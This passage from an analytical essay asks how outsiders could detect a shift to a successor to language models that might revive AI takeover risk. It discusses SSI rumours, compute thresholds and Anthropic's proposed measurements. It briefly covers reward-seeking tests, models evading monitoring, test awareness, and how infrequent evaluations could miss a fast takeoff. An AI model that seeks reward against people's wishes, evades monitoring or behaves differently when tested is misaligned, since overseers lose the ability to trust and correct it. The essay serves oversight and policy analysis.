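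Toy results are especially hard to interpret. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents that had seen no human language, and the agents developed symbols with recognisable meanings. This is close to what Byrnes says a brain-like learner should do, since children can also invent a language. Nine years later nobody has turned this work into a general AI system. If the method Byrnes fears exists today, its published results may look about as interesting as these, but treating every such result as a warning would nearly always be a mistake.

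Lasting learning is easier to test. An evaluator could teach a released system an unfamiliar skill, delete its saved notes and conversations, and test it again a month later. Remembering one skill would not be enough, because a company could retrain a language model each night on the day's conversations. A better test would set a series of tasks, each requiring something learned in the one before, and check that the system kept its older abilities. If a language model succeeded over several months, that would contradict Byrnes's main reason for thinking that language models are limited. Success by any other kind of system would be a strong sign of a shift.

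### Where the compute goes and what goes unpublished

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, what share of AI research is performed by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a first set of figures from Anthropic. The compute figures could reveal a shift if they separated work on language models from work on other learning methods, but not if they grouped all research into a single category.

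Even a detailed breakdown of a company's compute use would reveal the new method only if it used a noticeable amount. At Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations, one attempt would use 0.02% of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run, too little to notice in a company's accounts. A company pursuing the crude, compute-heavy version Greenblatt expects would have to take chips away from language models, and its staff, suppliers and investors would probably notice.

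Secrecy is a poor signal because so much AI research is already secret. Chollet has blamed OpenAI for the end of open publication at the leading companies. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, the company removed evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence may not concern a new paradigm, since a company would have just as much reason to hide a better way of training language models. Secrecy might be a better signal among small groups outside the big companies, where Byrnes expects the discovery to happen. But he also expects those groups to publish their early work, so the warning could be in a public paper that nobody has read carefully.

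### Signs that a shift would be dangerous

A shift could show several of these warning signs without reviving the old scenario. For example, if companies moved a tenth of their research compute to LeCun's world models and used them to run factories, that would be a real change of method with no obvious danger of takeover. Judging whether the old scenario had become more likely would require other evidence about speed, the number of winners and the AI's goals.

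The most useful facts for predicting the speed of a takeoff are how much compute the first impressive version needs and how steeply its ability rises with more compute. Two training runs, one with ten times the compute of the other, would give a rough estimate of that rise. If the smaller run used ten chips and the larger one was better by several standard deviations of human ability, existing data centres could make the method far more capable very quickly. A gain of one standard deviation from a run that already filled a large cluster would suggest a slow takeoff. The developers would be the first to know, and on Byrnes's view the larger run might itself produce superintelligence.

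The number of winners depends on how soon a second developer reproduces the result. If three companies announce similar systems within weeks, as often happens with language models, a single dominant project is unlikely. It would be more worrying if the leader stopped releasing its best systems while its research sped up, and if rivals could not say what they were missing. If several companies move compute to the new approach at once, several winners are more likely. A cheap result from one small laboratory is ambiguous, because others could copy it easily if they learned how it worked.

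To judge a system's goals, researchers would have to examine what it learned from, what its reward was, and how it behaves when that reward conflicts with what people want. Learning from little human data would be a warning sign, although it would not prove hostility. Existing tests may not work on a successor to language models. Højmark's test for reward-seeking works because a language model picks up beliefs about its grader from invented documents. Researchers would need another way to plant such beliefs in a system that learns mostly by acting. They would also have to repeat the test, because a system that keeps learning can change its aims after passing.

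### The case of Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is a real case for testing these signs. It has money, a famous founder and a declared interest in a different method, and it tells the public almost nothing.

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would help it increase its compute tenfold. NVIDIA said it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's research, but neither company disclosed a method or a result. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said its research was now worth scaling, and that the company had no product or revenue. SSI had also not released any notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever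 says the work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", which sounds close to the kind of system Byrnes worries about.

Nvidia's investment in SSI, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion according to Verdict, is weak evidence of a new paradigm. An outsider could reasonably have concluded from it that technically competent people had looked at the research and liked it, but Nvidia profits when AI companies buy its chips, and SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's. Nvidia has also invested in the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, whose work it described as customisable AI, as part of a deal for at least a gigawatt of the same equipment. SSI wants ten times the compute, which suggests that any method it has benefits from a very large computer. That fits Greenblatt's expectations better than the basement scenario.

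*Ilya新模型要来了* (机器之心, 2026) traces the rumours that followed in August to a handful of people. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had gained access to a model that would be the most important release of the year, but he did not name it. Later that day Andrew Curran, who follows AI news, shared what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

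The most specific claim appeared the next day in Globes, which reported that unnamed experts believed SSI's model changed its own parameters while reading a document, so that it would keep what it learned. The newspaper also quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company and said it knew everything the researcher had written in the past 15 years. This is poor evidence of lasting learning. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day produces about 5.5 million words in 15 years, and software that searches saved files could make a model seem to know all of them. Deleting the files and asking again would have shown whether the model had learned their contents.

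Even if the reports were accurate, they described a language model. Under the definition used for the takeover question, a system that starts with human text and then keeps learning is an improved language model rather than a successor. It would still matter a great deal, because it would remove the limit Byrnes considers most important while keeping the human concepts that come from text.

Globes expected a launch by the start of September. By early December SSI had apparently released neither a model nor a paper. The method may have failed, the launch may have slipped, or the company may have decided to keep a successful system to itself. This silence would be expected in Byrnes's scenario, but also if the launch were simply delayed.

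Bayes' rule gives a way to keep track of such evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | SSI has a successor) / P(evidence | it does not)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that SSI has a method that could replace language models, and judges the evidence as follows.

| Date in 2026 | New public evidence | How much likelier if SSI has a successor | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
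| Before 27 July | Interviews and fundraising | Starting point | 5% |
| 27 July | Nvidia invests after seeing the research | 2 times | 9.5% |
| 26 August | Investors' hints and unconfirmed reports | 1.5 times | 14% |
| Early December | No model or paper | 0.6 times | 9% |

The ratios are guesses, and the August reports deserve a low one because much of the excitement came from investors, who had a financial interest in it. Byrnes expects no release before superintelligence, so someone persuaded by him would not lower the estimate in December. But no plausible reading of these events would make a sceptic nearly certain. Outsiders would have learned more from an independent test of lasting learning, or from a comparison of SSI's results with its compute, than from everything published between July and December.

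### Why limits on training compute would miss a cheap method

Governments have mostly tried to identify dangerous AI systems by the compute used to train them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that this approach assumes AI advances through larger pretraining runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25.

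A method like Byrnes's would use far less compute than either threshold. His estimate of 2 × 10^22 operations is 5,000 times below the current threshold and 500 times below Anthropic's, which is 10^25. Even the higher estimate for the learning in a human lifetime, 3 × 10^23, is 33 times below Anthropic's. If a law counted each model separately, a company could make a thousand attempts at Byrnes's scale without reaching either threshold. Greenblatt's inefficient first version, at 3 × 10^26, would exceed both. A compute threshold would therefore catch the kind of new system that already gives the most warning.

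Lowering the threshold far enough would give regulators more training runs than they could examine. A limit of 10^22 operations would cover runs that cost less than $10,000 at 2025 prices, including work by university departments and hobbyists. Regulators would not know which unimpressive experiment to examine.

Proposals to slow AI development also overlook research that needs little compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress, but they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is sensible for language models, where large experiments matter most. If a new paradigm needed little compute, it would exempt the most important work.

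Byrnes thinks that knowing where every large data centre is and what it is running would help governments only slightly. He sees almost no prospect of regulating people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and a court later found the restrictions unconstitutional. A limit on compute might even hasten a shift, because companies that could not train larger models would have more reason to look for better methods.

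### What Anthropic proposes to measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan values loss as a research tool and for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

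Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, measuring ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. People could also easily mistake a change in training for a new paradigm. Ability rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, though both are language models.

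Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining or by using a method that does not predict tokens one at a time. Customers do not pay for a low loss. But to lower its score for general ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors.

He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for its largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. Still, the results suggest that a badly chosen limit could make models' goals less human without any change of paradigm, since Byrnes expects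 heavy reinforcement learning to wear away the influence of human text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a related point in Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways to train models. Pachocki himself thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

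Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement: a model's general ability once all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and both how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research.

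Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10^26 operations to train, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, even if nothing restrained its research. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His account supports Byrnes's view that the size of one training run is a poor guide to what a system can do, but it doesn't support the idea that a small group could do the research on ten chips.

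Kaplan's measures would be much better than compute thresholds at detecting a shift inside a leading company. A test of general ability works for any system that can take it, however it learns, and evaluators inside the company could see models the public cannot. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Public scores had risen by 9.5 points since Fable 5 came out in June, so the 6.9-point gap equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate.

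The measures would not cover a small group that had made no such commitment, and they might be taken too rarely even at a company that had made one. Evaluators who took readings every three months would get about two during a seven-month takeoff. If automated research shortened the takeoff to three weeks, they would have less than a one-in-four chance of getting any reading before it ended.
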